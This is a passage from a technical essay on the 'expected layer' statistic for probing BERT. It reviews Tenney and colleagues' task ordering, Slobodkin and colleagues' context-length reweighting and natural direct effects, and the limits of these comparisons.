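The expected layer is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.6 for A and 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.4 for B. B again looks later, even though both test sets are split evenly between short and long examples. With these gains, B has the higher expected layer whenever short examples make up the same share of both test sets and that share is between about 13% and 87%.

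Such differences could easily arise. In one task, the embeddings alone may be enough to resolve most short examples, while in another, the short examples may depend heavily on context. Two test sets can then match exactly in length and still differ in the examples that determine the expected layer.

One remedy is to compute the expected layer separately for each group and then average the results, weighting each group only by its share. For the two tasks in the table, this gives (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5 for A and (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 for B, so A is again higher than B, as it is within each group. The natural direct effect, which Slobodkin and colleagues use to compare tasks, averages the groups in this way.

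To get the same two values from whole test sets, a researcher would have to make 20% of the examples short for task A and 80% for task B. Only then would short and long examples have equal weight in both tasks. For the expected layer, making the two tasks' shares of short examples more alike can therefore make the weights less alike.

Averaging by share can make the result noisy. A group that makes up half the test set gets half the weight even if context improves its score by only one point, and an expected layer computed from such a small gain is mostly noise. The original formula gives these groups little weight. Share-based averages are better for comparing two tasks on equal terms, but they are reliable only if context improves the score enough in every group.

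### How far the value can move

If every group's gain is positive, the weights are positive and add up to one, so the expected layer of the whole set lies between the lowest and highest expected layers of its groups. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, call measures with this property "logic-respecting" and show that not every common measure has it. Their example is the odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome with and without treatment. In one invented population, it is about 0.17 for both women and men, but 0.26 for the two groups combined.

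A test set with only one kind of example gives that group's own expected layer, so the lowest and highest values come from single-group test sets. Every value between them is attainable by mixing groups. To give group c a weight of w(c), a researcher can set its share of the examples in proportion to w(c)/G_c, so a group with a smaller gain needs more examples for the same weight.

Two tasks can swap places if and only if their ranges share more than an endpoint, provided the researcher can choose each task's mix separately. In the example, A's range runs from 3 to 6 and B's from 2 to 5, so some mixes put A first and others put B first. If B's groups had expected layers of 1 and 2.5 instead, B would come first whatever the mix. Non-overlapping ranges are therefore much stronger evidence for an order than a difference between two whole-set values.

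Negative gains break this rule. Suppose half the test set has a gain of 0.4 and an expected layer of 3, while accuracy on the other half falls by 0.1, all of it at layer 6. The expected layer of the whole set is (0.5 × 0.4 × 3 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 6) / (0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.1) = 2, which is lower than the value for either half. A group with no net gain can also break the rule. Its own expected layer is undefined, but if its score rises at one layer and falls back at another, it still affects the numerator for the whole set. With F1, the value can fall just outside the range even when all gains are positive, as the earlier example showed.

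The ranges also depend on how finely the researcher divides the examples. Splitting a group into smaller ones can widen the range but not narrow it, as long as the gains remain positive. In the extreme case, a researcher could select only the examples that the probes first get right at layer 1, or only those they first get right at the top layer. The ranges for almost any two tasks would then overlap, and the overlap would mean very little. Small groups also produce extreme values by chance. An overlap undermines a claimed order only if the groups are large and are defined without reference to the layers at which the probes succeed. Context length meets the second condition because researchers can measure it without running a probe.

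### Changing the test set and changing the training set

All of this assumes that the probes stay the same and only the test examples change. Changing the examples used to train the probes can alter every probe's mixing weights and classifier, and therefore each group's scores, gain and expected layer. No formula based on the old scores can predict the new values.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021), in *Test Harder than You Train*, measured how much the training mix can affect a probe's accuracy. They trained probes on single layers of BERT-base to name the grammatical relation between two words, and tested them on pairs more than four positions apart. Probes trained on the full range of distances reached up to 85% accuracy on these pairs. Probes trained only on neighbouring words reached at most 46%, and adding pairs two positions apart raised the maximum to 62%. The smaller size of these restricted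 training sets explains little of the difference, since randomly halving the full training set lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point.

Kunz and Kuhlmann also found changes in the shape of the accuracy curve across layers. These matter because an equal loss of accuracy at every layer would leave the expected layer unchanged. In one experiment, they trained probes only on the examples that earlier probes had learned quickly. Accuracy on the slowly learned examples then kept falling towards the higher layers, although syntactic probes usually do best in the middle of the model. In another, they trained part-of-speech probes on examples with a low training loss and tested them on those with a high one. Accuracy collapsed in layers 6 to 8, where probes trained on the full set did best. These results make it unlikely that a cumulative expected layer would stay the same, but they do not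 show how far it would move, because the probes were single-layer.

The training mix can also affect some tasks more than others. In *Dive into the Chasm*, Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024) probed language models on arguments about eight topics, such as gun control and nuclear energy. They compared probes trained and tested on the same topics with probes tested on topics absent from their training data. For BERT, testing on unseen topics lowered F1 by 3.8 points on entities and 1.0 on part-of-speech tagging, and barely changed it on dependencies. They did not compare layers, but a mismatch between training and test data evidently affects tasks unequally, so a comparison of tasks can't ignore it.

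Slobodkin and colleagues trained each probe on a task's whole training set and divided only the test set by context length, because this takes less computation. Their method lets researchers study the test mix by itself, but training fits each probe's mixing weights mainly to the most common kinds of example. If 90% of the training examples are short, a high expected layer for long examples may partly reflect a probe fitted mainly to short ones.

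The alternative is to train separate probes for each group. With five groups per task, seven tasks on BERT-base would require 455 probes instead of 91, and the probes for rare groups would have little training data. The group values would also no longer average to the expected layer of the original probes, because they would come from different classifiers.

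## What studies found on test sets taken as they come

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney and colleagues computed the expected layer on whole datasets, without controlling the mix of examples in each. Later studies have applied the statistic to parts of a sentence's grammatical tree or located linguistic information by other means, and many also used their data as they found it. Researchers using this design can observe that two tasks differ in depth, but they do not control for other differences between the tasks.

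### Eight tasks in BERT-large

The 2019 study trained edge probes for eight tasks on the 24-layer BERT-large and summarized each task by its expected layer and its centre of gravity. The values below have one decimal place.

| Task | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 3.4 | 11.7 |
| Constituents | 3.8 | 13.1 |
| Dependencies | 5.7 | 13.8 |
| Entities | 4.6 | 13.2 |
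| Semantic roles | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| Coreference | 9.5 | 15.8 |
| Semantic proto-roles | 9.9 | 12.7 |
| Relation classification | 9.4 | 12.8 |

Tenney and colleagues described a natural progression through five of the eight tasks: part-of-speech tagging, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The expected layers rise in this order. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, because there are 120 ways to rank five tasks and the classical pipeline order existed long before the experiment. The centres of gravity follow the same order, except that semantic roles are slightly lower than dependencies. When Niu and colleagues later tested all eight tasks, the expected layer correlated very strongly with the pipeline order, while the centre of gravity correlated weakly.

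Some steps in the order are much more secure than others. Part-of-speech tagging and constituents are only 0.4 layers apart. In the earlier edge-probing results, context improved part-of-speech tagging by 8.8 points, and with a gain of that size, an error of less than 0.2 points in the full probe's score would close the gap. The gap of about three layers between semantic roles and coreference is harder to explain as noise. Context improves both tasks by about 16 points, so one full probe's score would have to be off by more than two points to close that gap.

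Entities fit the order less well. The poster by Tenney and colleagues places entity recognition after parsing, as in the classical pipeline, but the expected layer for entities is more than one layer lower than for dependencies. Many entity examples are first classified correctly at layer 1, and the rest gradually over the higher layers. This may be because a few neighbouring words are enough to recognise most names, while finer distinctions, such as whether a place name refers to a city or an organisation, need more of the sentence.

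The average can therefore be 4.6 even if little happens around layers 4 and 5. If, hypothetically, 70% of the gain came at layer 1 and the other 30% were spread evenly over layers 2 to 24, the expected layer would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 13 = 4.6, the same as the real value for entities. Each layer from 2 to 24 would add only about 1.3% of the gain.

Proto-roles and relation classification have no fixed place in the classical pipeline. Their expected layers are close to that of coreference, but their centres of gravity are about three layers lower than coreference's, near the value of 12 that equal mixing weights would give. Tenney and colleagues found that the weights for both tasks were close to uniform and that scores kept improving across nearly all the layers. They suggested that BERT may have difficulty representing the right abstractions for these tasks, or that semantic information may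 be inherently harder to localize. For proto-roles, the small dataset is another possible reason, since a short training run may not move the mixing weights far if they start out equal.

The order among these last three tasks is also uncertain, since their expected layers span only half a layer. The data do support the conclusion that all three have higher expected layers than the other five tasks.

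### Early gains and late weights

The expected layers for all eight tasks are below 10, although BERT-large has 24 layers. Tenney and colleagues found the largest differential scores for many tasks in layers 1 to 7. Niu and colleagues read the published charts and found that the largest gain for every task came in one of the first four layers, and for six of the eight tasks in layer 1. The tasks therefore differ less in where their largest gain occurs than in how much they improve at higher layers.

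Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts. A probe can guess many examples from shallow statistics, such as which words tend to occur next to each other, but may not get harder examples right until much later layers. In "the run", for instance, "the" makes it very likely that "run" is a noun, so a probe can guess the tag without a full analysis of the sentence. If this explanation is right, a low expected layer shows that a dataset contains many examples with easy contextual clues, not that BERT completes the linguistic analysis in its lowest layers. For part-of-speech tagging, the expected layer of 3.4 depends mainly on the 11% of words whose tags are wrong at layer 0.

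The mixing weights are largest in roughly layers 9 to 20, well above the layers that bring the largest gains. Tenney and colleagues noticed that when a task's weights were highly concentrated, the largest ones were at or just above the highest layers that still improved the score. A probe that can use every layer evidently relies most on those that let it classify the harder examples correctly too. This is consistent with the result for coreference, whose centre of gravity is 15.8, about six layers above its expected layer. The two statistics agree better on the order of the five pipeline tasks than on their depth, which is one reason to be wary of assigning a task to a particular layer.

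### The same order in BERT-base

Tenney and colleagues repeated the experiment on BERT-base and found the same general order. They also saw a "stretching effect", in which the information for a task tended to concentrate at the same relative depth in both models. For example, information concentrated around layer 4 of 12 in BERT-base would tend to be around layer 8 of 24 in BERT-large. Relative depth is therefore more useful than layer number for comparing models of different sizes.

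This agreement makes it unlikely that the order is an accident of one trained model, since the two models have different weights, different numbers of layers and separately trained probes. But BERT-base and BERT-large learned from the same text with the same training tasks, and the researchers probed them with the same labelled datasets. If coreference has a high expected layer because many of its examples link distant words, that will probably be true in both models. Repeating the experiment on another model therefore can't show whether the order comes from the tasks themselves or from the examples used to test them.

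The datasets differ in many ways. A part-of-speech example contains a single token and has dozens of possible labels, while a coreference example contains two spans, which can be far apart, and has a yes-or-no label. The datasets for constituents and dependencies, two views of a sentence's grammar, use different texts. Any of these differences could affect the layer at which the probes succeed, and Slobodkin and colleagues later tested one of them, context length.

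The results establish a repeatable order on these datasets, with these probes, in two versions of BERT. This is a useful description, and it was surprising enough to need explaining. Showing that syntactic information appears earlier because it is syntactic requires comparing tasks that differ in little else.

### Revisions within a sentence

Tenney and colleagues also examined whether the order that is consistent on average holds in single sentences. They used the OntoNotes development set, which has labels for five of the eight tasks on the same text. They collected the probes' predictions at every layer and used a heuristic to pick out ambiguous sentences.

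One test sentence contains the words "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". Toronto here is a sports team, and "smoked" means "beat". The entity probes that use only the lowest layers label "toronto" as a geopolitical entity, the category for cities and countries. By layer 2 or 3, the semantic-role probes label it ARG1, the one acted upon. Over layers 3 to 7, the entity label changes from geopolitical entity to organisation. The classical pipeline determines entity types before semantic roles, so this sentence reverses that order.

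Tenney and colleagues interpret the change as a revision in which the entity type changes to fit the role of "toronto" once that role is clear. The sequence is consistent with this but does not show that one change caused the other. The role and entity probes are separate classifiers, and neither receives the other's output. Information from "playoffs" or "hits" could have reached the vector for "toronto" in layers 3 to 7 and changed the entity label independently of the semantic role. Testing for causation would require removing the role information from the vectors and checking whether the entity label still changed.

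A second sentence begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "china today" is a television network. The text is in lower case, so no capital letters mark the name. The label for "today" changes from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and its entity type changes from date to organisation in layers 4 and 5. ARG0, the semantic role of the one who acts, appears in the probes' output only from layers 6 to 9. Here too the early labels are wrong, but they are corrected in roughly the pipeline order.

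Tenney and colleagues write that individual examples often depart from the average order. Sentences chosen for their ambiguity can show that this happens and that the average order need not be a fixed sequence of steps, but not how often it happens in ordinary text. In a strict pipeline, a mistake about "toronto" would carry through to every later program, whereas a probe can still recover the right answer from the vectors in BERT's higher layers.

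### Small phrases and main clauses

*Derivational Probing* uses the expected layer to test whether BERT represents the links inside small phrases before the links of the main clause. In "The concert caused a major stir", the small phrases are "The concert" and "a major stir", and the main-clause links join the verb "caused" to "concert" and "stir". If the phrases come first, the order is bottom-up. The study also considers a top-down order, in which the main clause comes first, and a parallel order.

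All these links come from the same sentences and the same probes, which removes several of the problems of comparing eight separate datasets. The study uses a structural probe, a method that Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019. The probe learns a matrix B that maps the words' vectors to a new space, where the distance between words i and j is

d(i, j) = ‖B m_i − B m_j‖

Here m_i is the scalar mix of word i's vectors from layer 0 up to layer l. Training pushes this distance towards the number of links between the two words in the sentence's dependency tree, so directly linked words should be about one unit apart. An algorithm then builds the tree that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The score S(l) for main-clause links is the share of those links that appear in this tree, and the score for each type of phrase is calculated the same way.

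The data are 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, split into 40,000 for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. The researchers left out sentences with relative clauses or clausal subjects, and kept only the four most common combinations of subject, object, prepositional phrase and attribute (such as "music professors" in "Her parents were music professors"). They took the reference trees from spaCy, an automatic parser, so the probes learned to match its analyses, including any errors.

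In both BERT-base and BERT-large, the main-clause links had the highest expected layer for all four combinations, and the links inside subjects, objects and prepositional phrases tended to have lower ones. This bottom-up order suggests that BERT encodes different parts of the same syntax tree at different depths.

But main-clause links may also be longer. A verb's object often has an article and adjectives in front of it, and a long subject can put several words between its noun and the verb. The study's example sentences give some idea of the difference. The numbers below show how many positions apart the linked words are, and are not from the study.

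| Sentence | Main-clause links | Links inside phrases |
|---|---|---|
| The concert caused a major stir. | 1, 3 | 1, 2, 1 |
| The match ended in a goalless draw. | 1, 1 | 1, 3, 2, 1 |
| Her parents were music professors. | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |
| The film received positive reviews from critics. | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |

The average is 1.7 positions for main-clause links and 1.3 for links inside phrases. The difference is reversed in the second sentence, because "in" is next to "ended" but three positions from "draw". Four short sentences are weak evidence about the 50,000, and subjects on Wikipedia are often longer than "The match". But if main-clause links are typically longer in the full data, and longer links become readable in higher layers, link length could produce some or all of the bottom-up order.

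The study reports no control for link length. Adding one would be fairly easy, because the 5,000 test sentences contain at least 10,000 main-clause links. A researcher could compute the expected layer separately for links of one, two and three positions, and check whether it is still later for main-clause links at each length. Restricting the data to single-clause sentences removes the longest and most complicated structures, but it does not make the two kinds of link equally long.

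The same experiment on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, gave similar expected layers for phrases and main clauses. The sentences had the same link lengths as before, so longer links do not come later in every model. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its vector for a verb, unlike BERT's, contains nothing about an object that follows it. Link length could therefore still explain the order in BERT. The bottom-up order is so far a finding about BERT, not about transformers in general.

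### Does the order matter for grammar?

*Derivational Probing* also examined whether the depth of main-clause links is related to how well BERT handles subject-verb agreement. The test sentences had a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes." The incorrect version has "avoids", which would fit "architect" but not "senators". The researchers hid each token in turn, combined the probabilities BERT gave the hidden tokens, and counted a success when the correct sentence had the higher total. BERT-base succeeded on 984 of 1,000 pairs and BERT-large on 983.

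They then compared the expected layers of the successes and the failures. Main-clause links tended to appear earlier in the failures than in the successes in BERT-base, but later in BERT-large. In one BERT-large success, the subject and verb came together at around layer 5, compared with around layer 12 in one failure. The study suggests that there is a best range of layers for putting the main clause together, and that agreement suffers when this happens too early or too late.

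This is a weak basis for such a conclusion, because there were only 16 failures in BERT-base and 17 in BERT-large. Each sentence has two main-clause links, one to the subject and one to the object, so the expected layer for the failures depends on only 32 or 34 links, and a single link changes the score by about three percentage points. The error bars show how much the results vary between the probes' five random seeds, not how much they would vary with another set of failed sentences. The opposite directions in the two models could reflect a best range in the middle or chance. A larger set of difficult sentences would help to distinguish these explanations.

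### Newer models

BERT and GPT-2 are small and old by current standards. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2026) probed 25 models, from BERT-base to Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B, in six languages. It looked at inflection, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, and lexical identity, meaning which dictionary word a form belongs to. For example, "walked" and "walks" both belong to "walk".

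A linear probe could read inflection throughout the models. Lexical identity was prominent in the early layers and became harder to read with depth. These results show how readable each property is at a given layer. They don't give the expected layer or show whether the order of parsing, semantic roles and coreference holds in newer models.

The expected layer is a poor summary for some properties. Lexical identity is clearly and steadily lost with depth, but the expected layer would barely reflect this, because a cumulative probe can still identify words from the embeddings. If a probe can read inflection at every layer, it makes little sense to look for a single location, although the expected layer could still show where context resolves ambiguous forms.

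### Where 56 probing studies found syntax

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on what transformer language models know about syntax. In 56 studies that used probes and reported results by layer, the probes most often read syntactic information best from the middle layers.

This is compatible with the low expected layers in BERT-large, where the three syntactic tasks have values from 3.4 to 5.7, or 14% to 24% of the way up the model. The review reports where probing performance was strongest, and a score can peak well above the layers that brought most of its gain. The claim that a model "has syntax in its middle layers" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the measure.

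The count of 56 also overstates how precisely the studies in the review agree. Graichen and colleagues note that the line between "middle" and "upper" layers is somewhat subjective and varies from study to study. The studies usually described syntactic information as stronger in the middle layers, not as absent elsewhere. They also don't cover a broad range of models and languages. Across the whole review, 30% of the results concern BERT alone, 58% concern BERT or its variants, and 69% of the articles cover only English. The review is about syntax, so it can't show whether semantic information peaks in higher layers.

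In a larger group of 147 probing studies, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, though Graichen and colleagues caution that journals and conferences may favour positive results. They found no substantial differences in probing success between kinds of syntactic phenomena, but tests of the models' behaviour did show differences. Models did better on agreement, for example, than on several phenomena where syntax and meaning interact. This mismatch is further evidence that a probe can read information from a model's vectors without showing how well the model uses it.

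Graichen and colleagues call for more experiments that intervene on a model's internal vectors, because 81% of the work they reviewed only observes them. Such experiments can test whether a model uses syntactic information at a particular layer. They would not be enough to make the expected layers of two tasks comparable, which also requires controlling the examples in the test sets.

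## What happens when the test set is thresholded or reweighted by context length

Invented numbers can show that a different mix of examples could reverse the order of two tasks. Slobodkin and colleagues tested whether this happens in BERT by changing the mix of context lengths in the test sets of seven edge-probing tasks: constituents, dependencies, entities, semantic roles, coreference, proto-roles and relation classification. The eighth task, part-of-speech tagging, always labels a single token, so its context length doesn't vary.

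The experiments use BERT-base. The model and the trained probes stay the same throughout, so any change in a task's expected layer comes from the choice of test examples.

### What context length measures

Slobodkin and colleagues describe context length as the minimum length of text that a model must process to make a prediction. They estimate it from the labelled spans. For a task with two spans, it is the distance from the start of the earlier span to the end of the later one, and for a task with one span, it is the length of that span.

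The table applies this definition to examples from the edge-probing datasets. Length is the position of the last word minus the position of the first, so a single word has length 0. Counting words instead would add one to every value.

| Task | Labelled span or spans | Context length |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | "Disney" | 0 |
| Constituents | "is a global brand" | 3 |
| Dependencies | "Atmosphere" and "fun" in "Atmosphere is always fun" | 3 |
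| Coreference | "Disney" and "it" in "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand" | 3 |
| Semantic roles | "The important thing about Disney" and "is" | 5 |
| Relation classification | "burst" and "pressure" in "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure" | 7 |

Context length is easy to measure without running a probe, but it is only a rough guide to how much context a prediction needs. For entities, it is the length of the name, which can be too low because the useful clues may be farther away. For example, "Disney" could be a person or a company, and the words that show which, "global brand", are six and seven positions to the right.

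Context length can also overstate how much context a probe needs. Two mentions of "Barack Obama" a hundred words apart have a large context length, but a probe can match the names from the embeddings alone. Long phrases may be easy too, since the first word or two often show what kind of phrase it is. In the edge-probing study, Tenney and colleagues gave a probe ELMo's context-free word vectors and let it use two tokens on either side of each word. On constituents, this probe did as well as one with access to the full ELMo model, so labelling a phrase evidently took little information from beyond its immediate surroundings, whatever the phrase's length.

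Two examples with the same context length may need very different amounts of context. A length of 3 can mean a four-word name in one task and two words separated by two others in another. Matching tasks by length removes one difference between them, but it doesn't make their examples equally hard.

Length is still worth testing because it clearly matters within some tasks. When Tenney and colleagues sorted dependencies by distance, the full ELMo model's F1 was only 7 points lower for words with eight others between them than for adjacent words. F1 dropped much faster for probes limited to nearby words. *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019) found a similar pattern in translation models. With the embeddings alone, performance on dependencies dropped quickly as the words moved further apart. Each higher layer did better than the one below at every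 distance, and performance fell less with distance in the higher layers. The study scored each layer separately and did not compute an expected layer, but its results suggest that long dependencies gain more from the upper layers than short ones do.

### Raising the length limit

In their first experiment, Slobodkin and colleagues limited the test set to examples with short contexts, then gradually raised the length limit, computing the expected layer each time. The expected layer rose with the limit for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relation classification. A researcher who had collected shorter examples for one of these tasks would therefore have placed that task lower in BERT.

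Thresholding tends to understate how much the expected layer differs between short and long examples, because raising the length limit keeps all the shorter examples in the selection. Suppose context adds 60 correct answers among the shortest examples, 30 among medium ones and 10 among the longest, and the expected layers of these groups are 3, 5 and 7. If the score is accuracy, the expected layer is 3 for the shortest examples alone, about 3.7 with the medium ones included, and 4 for the whole set. This is a rise of one layer, although the shortest and longest groups differ by four.

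The expected layer rises at each step only if the newly added examples have a higher expected layer than all the shorter ones taken together. If the longest examples in this case had an expected layer of 3.5 instead of 7, the final step would lower the overall value slightly, from 3.67 to 3.65, even though the longest examples would still have a higher expected layer than the shortest. A flat or falling stretch in the curve is therefore weak evidence that length has stopped mattering, and it may also occur because few examples are left to add.

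Giving two tasks the same limit on context length doesn't make them comparable. With a limit of 10, most entities would probably still be names of a few words, while coreference pairs could be spread over all the permitted lengths, so the average lengths would be very different.

### A reversal between dependencies and entities

Slobodkin and colleagues next compared tasks on examples of similar context length. They sorted the test examples into bins three tokens wide and computed the expected layer for each bin. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities in every bin. But when the researchers used only dependencies with a context length of 9 or more and only entities with a context length of 3 to 5, dependencies had the higher expected layer. In the appendix, they reverse the order of semantic roles and constituents in the same way.

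In these results, dependencies of length 3 to 5 come first, followed by entities of the same length, dependencies of length 9 or more, and entities of length 9 or more. For both tasks, the shorter and longer examples differ more from each other than the two tasks do at either length.

This result is a little surprising for entities, since a long name gives the probe more words to recognise. One possible explanation is that long entities are often of a different type, such as book titles or the full names of institutions, in which case the effect would come from the type of entity rather than its length.

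Test sets this lopsided wouldn't arise by accident, so the reversal mainly shows what is possible, but ordinary datasets can have a milder version of the same problem. On whole test sets, Tenney and colleagues found a higher expected layer for dependencies than for entities in BERT-large (5.7 versus 4.6), the opposite of the order within the bins. The two studies used different versions of BERT, so length may not fully explain the difference, though the general order of tasks was the same in both versions.

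For this pair, controlling for length also brings the result closer to the classical pipeline, which places entity recognition after parsing. Differences in length can therefore hide an order that fits the pipeline as well as produce one. This makes whole-set values a poor test of a pipeline order, and it means the experiments are not simply evidence against one.

### The natural direct effect

Comparing two tasks within one bin gives what is called a controlled direct effect in causal analysis. It is easy to interpret, but each bin has its own result. To get a single figure for each comparison, Slobodkin and colleagues adapted the natural direct effect from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013).

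Pearl illustrates direct effects with a contraceptive pill that doctors suspect of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also raises the risk of clots, and the pill prevents pregnancies, so its total effect combines a possible harm with an indirect benefit. The size of that benefit depends on how many of the women would otherwise have become pregnant, which varies by population. The direct effect excludes this benefit, so it should vary less between populations. In the comparison of tasks, the task corresponds to the pill, context length to pregnancy, and the expected layer to the risk of clots.

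Another of Pearl's examples shows the difference between "controlled" and "natural" direct effects. A drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which may affect how well the drug works. The controlled direct effect is the drug's effect when every patient takes the same fixed dose of aspirin. The natural direct effect is its effect when each patient takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug. This second effect shows whether the drug would still work if the manufacturer found a way to prevent the headaches.

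For two linguistic tasks A and B, the natural direct effect is

NDE(A → B) = Σ P(z | A) [E_B(z) − E_A(z)], summed over the bins z

Here P(z | A) is the share of task A's examples that fall in bin z, and E_A(z) and E_B(z) are the two tasks' expected layers in that bin. A positive result means B's expected layer is later than A's, on average, over the lengths in A's test set.

*Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) points out that there is one controlled direct effect for each value held fixed, but only two natural direct effects. For a pair of tasks A and B, there are two because the reference lengths can come from either task. Seven tasks form 21 pairs and so have 42 natural direct effects.

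Even the order of the tasks can differ between the two versions. In the invented example below, task B comes before task A on short examples and after it on long ones.

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Expected layer of A | 3 | 6 |
| Expected layer of B | 2 | 7 |
| Share of A's examples | 90% | 10% |
| Share of B's examples | 30% | 70% |

Weighted by A's lengths, the average difference (B minus A) is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8, so B comes earlier. Weighted by B's lengths, it is 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 1 = 0.4, so B comes later. Both results are correct, because the difference between the tasks depends on length, which a single average can't show. If one task comes first in every bin, as dependencies do compared with entities, both weightings must give the same order.

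Slobodkin and colleagues note that researchers can impose any distribution of context lengths on both tasks, not just one taken from the tasks themselves. Similarly, *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) treats the natural direct effect as a special case of a "standardized" direct effect, which allows any reference distribution.

When there are more than two tasks, reweighting them all to a common distribution of context lengths gives a consistent ranking, because each task has a single average. Natural direct effects use different reference lengths for different pairs of tasks, so they could in principle put A before B, B before C, and C before A. However, a common distribution requires every task to have enough examples in every length bin.

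### How much the gaps changed

When Slobodkin and colleagues replaced the ordinary difference in expected layers with the natural direct effect, the gap between one pair of tasks grew more than 50-fold, a change of 1.24 layers. For another pair, it shrank by 86%, or 0.73 layers.

The 50-fold increase is so large because the two tasks were practically tied to begin with. A change of 1.24 layers can be an increase of that size only if the original difference was less than about 0.03 layers. The change in layers is more informative. It is about a tenth of BERT-base's depth, and it left the tasks about one and a quarter layers apart. In the other pair, the figures imply that a gap of about 0.85 layers shrank to about 0.12, which is close to a tie.

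These changes are large compared with many of the differences researchers want to interpret. In BERT-large, which has twice as many layers as BERT-base, dependencies and semantic roles are only 0.8 layers apart on whole test sets. Averaging over lengths differently could easily create or remove a gap of that size.

But it isn't clear that different context lengths caused all of either change. Moving from the ordinary difference to the natural direct effect gives both tasks the same context lengths, but it also weights the bins by share alone, so the bins where context helps most no longer get extra weight.

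The second change can be large on its own. In the earlier example, where both test sets were half short and half long, task B was 0.8 layers later than task A by the ordinary expected layer, but one layer earlier within each length group. The natural direct effect for the same data is −1, a difference of 1.8 layers from the ordinary result, even though the two test sets have identical length distributions.

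For the same reason, the natural direct effect can differ from what you get by the more obvious procedure of resampling B's test set to match A's lengths and then recomputing the expected layer. In that example, the lengths already match, so resampling would change nothing. The resampled comparison describes the examples that context helps the probes get right, in two test sets with the same lengths. The natural direct effect is the average of the differences between the tasks at each length.

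In real tasks, the gain probably differs between bins. In the translation models, the embeddings alone did much worse on distant dependencies than on close ones, so context could improve accuracy more on the distant ones. If the same is true in BERT, long dependencies have more weight in the ordinary expected layer than their share of the examples, and the natural direct effect removes that extra weight.

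One more calculation would separate the two changes. A researcher could average each task's length bins, weighting each bin by its share of that task's examples, and then take the difference between the tasks. Comparing this difference with the ordinary one would show the effect of the new weights, and comparing it with the natural direct effect would show the effect of matching the lengths.

### The 196 rankings

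Each task also has a range of possible expected layers, from the lowest value in any bin to the highest. Two tasks whose ranges overlap can come in either order. With more than two tasks, a ranking is possible if no task comes after another whose whole range is higher. Suppose three tasks A, B and C have ranges of 2 to 4, 3 to 5 and 4.5 to 6. A must come before C, but B can go anywhere, so three of the six orders are possible: ABC, BAC and ACB. Slobodkin and colleagues found 196 possible rankings of their seven tasks.

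Researchers have used the expected layer to establish a single order of tasks, yet changing the context lengths makes 196 orders possible. That is about 4% of the 5,040 conceivable orders of seven tasks. If four tasks always came before the other three, but each group could be in any order, there would be 24 × 6 = 144 possible rankings. A total of 196 is therefore compatible with a fairly clear division between earlier and later tasks, with much of the order inside each group undecided.

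The count also allows each task a different mix of lengths, including extreme ones. One ranking might require coreference examples that are all short and entity examples that are all long. Some of the 196 rankings place entities before dependencies, although dependencies come before entities in every bin. If all seven tasks had to share the same mix of lengths, and the calculation weighted each bin by its share of examples, those rankings would be impossible and the count would fall, perhaps by a lot.

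The figure of 196 is best read as the worst case for how badly an uncontrolled comparison could mislead. It doesn't estimate how uncertain the order is once researchers have matched the lengths, or show which rankings are likely with ordinary datasets. For someone who wants to know what BERT does, a list of the pairs that never change places would be more useful than the total, because their order holds for any choice of context lengths.

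### Missing error bars

The text of the paper gives no confidence intervals and doesn't report retraining the probes with other random seeds. This matters more for bins than for whole test sets, since each bin has fewer examples. It is also a reason to be cautious about small differences between bins, because Niu and colleagues later found variation between seeds when they ran a different kind of probe 20 times.

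Entities are a particular concern because context improves their scores so little. On BERT-base, Tenney and colleagues measured a gain of 5.3 F1 points, from 90.9 to 96.2. If a bin had the same gain and an expected layer of 3, an error of half a point in its last score would move the expected layer by about 0.85. Half a point is the upper limit of the confidence interval for the whole entity test set, and the interval for a single bin would be wider. Errors that the probes share partly cancel out, but long names are rare, so the results for the bins with the longest entities are the most doubtful.

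Dependencies come before entities in every bin, which is stronger evidence than the same order in a single bin would be. But the bins are not independent, because the same trained probes produced all the values. The changes of 1.24 and 0.73 layers are harder to judge. The researchers may have picked them from 42 natural direct effects because they were large, and the largest of many noisy results tend to be overestimates.

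Noise probably also inflates the count of 196 possible rankings. The ends of each range are the highest and lowest values among several bins, so random errors tend to push them outwards. Wider ranges overlap more, which can only add possible rankings. Resampling the test examples many times and recounting the rankings would give a rough estimate of this effect without training any new probes.

### Is long context part of the task?

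Slobodkin and colleagues call context length a mediator because the choice of task affects the lengths of the examples, which in turn affect the expected layer. If length were a confounder, it would have to influence both the choice of task and the expected layer, but it makes little sense here for length to influence the choice of task.

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) lists mediators among the "bad controls" for estimating a total effect, because controlling for them blocks some of that effect. Whether to control for context length therefore depends on whether the researcher wants to measure the total effect.

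Coreference is the clearest case. Writers use pronouns and repeated names to keep track of people and things over long stretches of text, so distant links are arguably a central part of the task. In "Mary washed her car", the two mentions are close together and can be connected largely through grammar. A test set of only such pairs would test a narrow version of coreference.

Matching lengths can also produce comparisons that hardly correspond to anything in real text. Reweighting coreference to the lengths of the entity examples turns it into a task about mentions a few words apart. Reweighting entities to the lengths of the coreference examples would require many names dozens of words long. Few or no such names exist, so the calculation relies on whatever falls in the highest bin. If that bin is "9 or longer", it might contain ten-word names for one task and mentions fifty words apart for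 the other, so the lengths would not really match.

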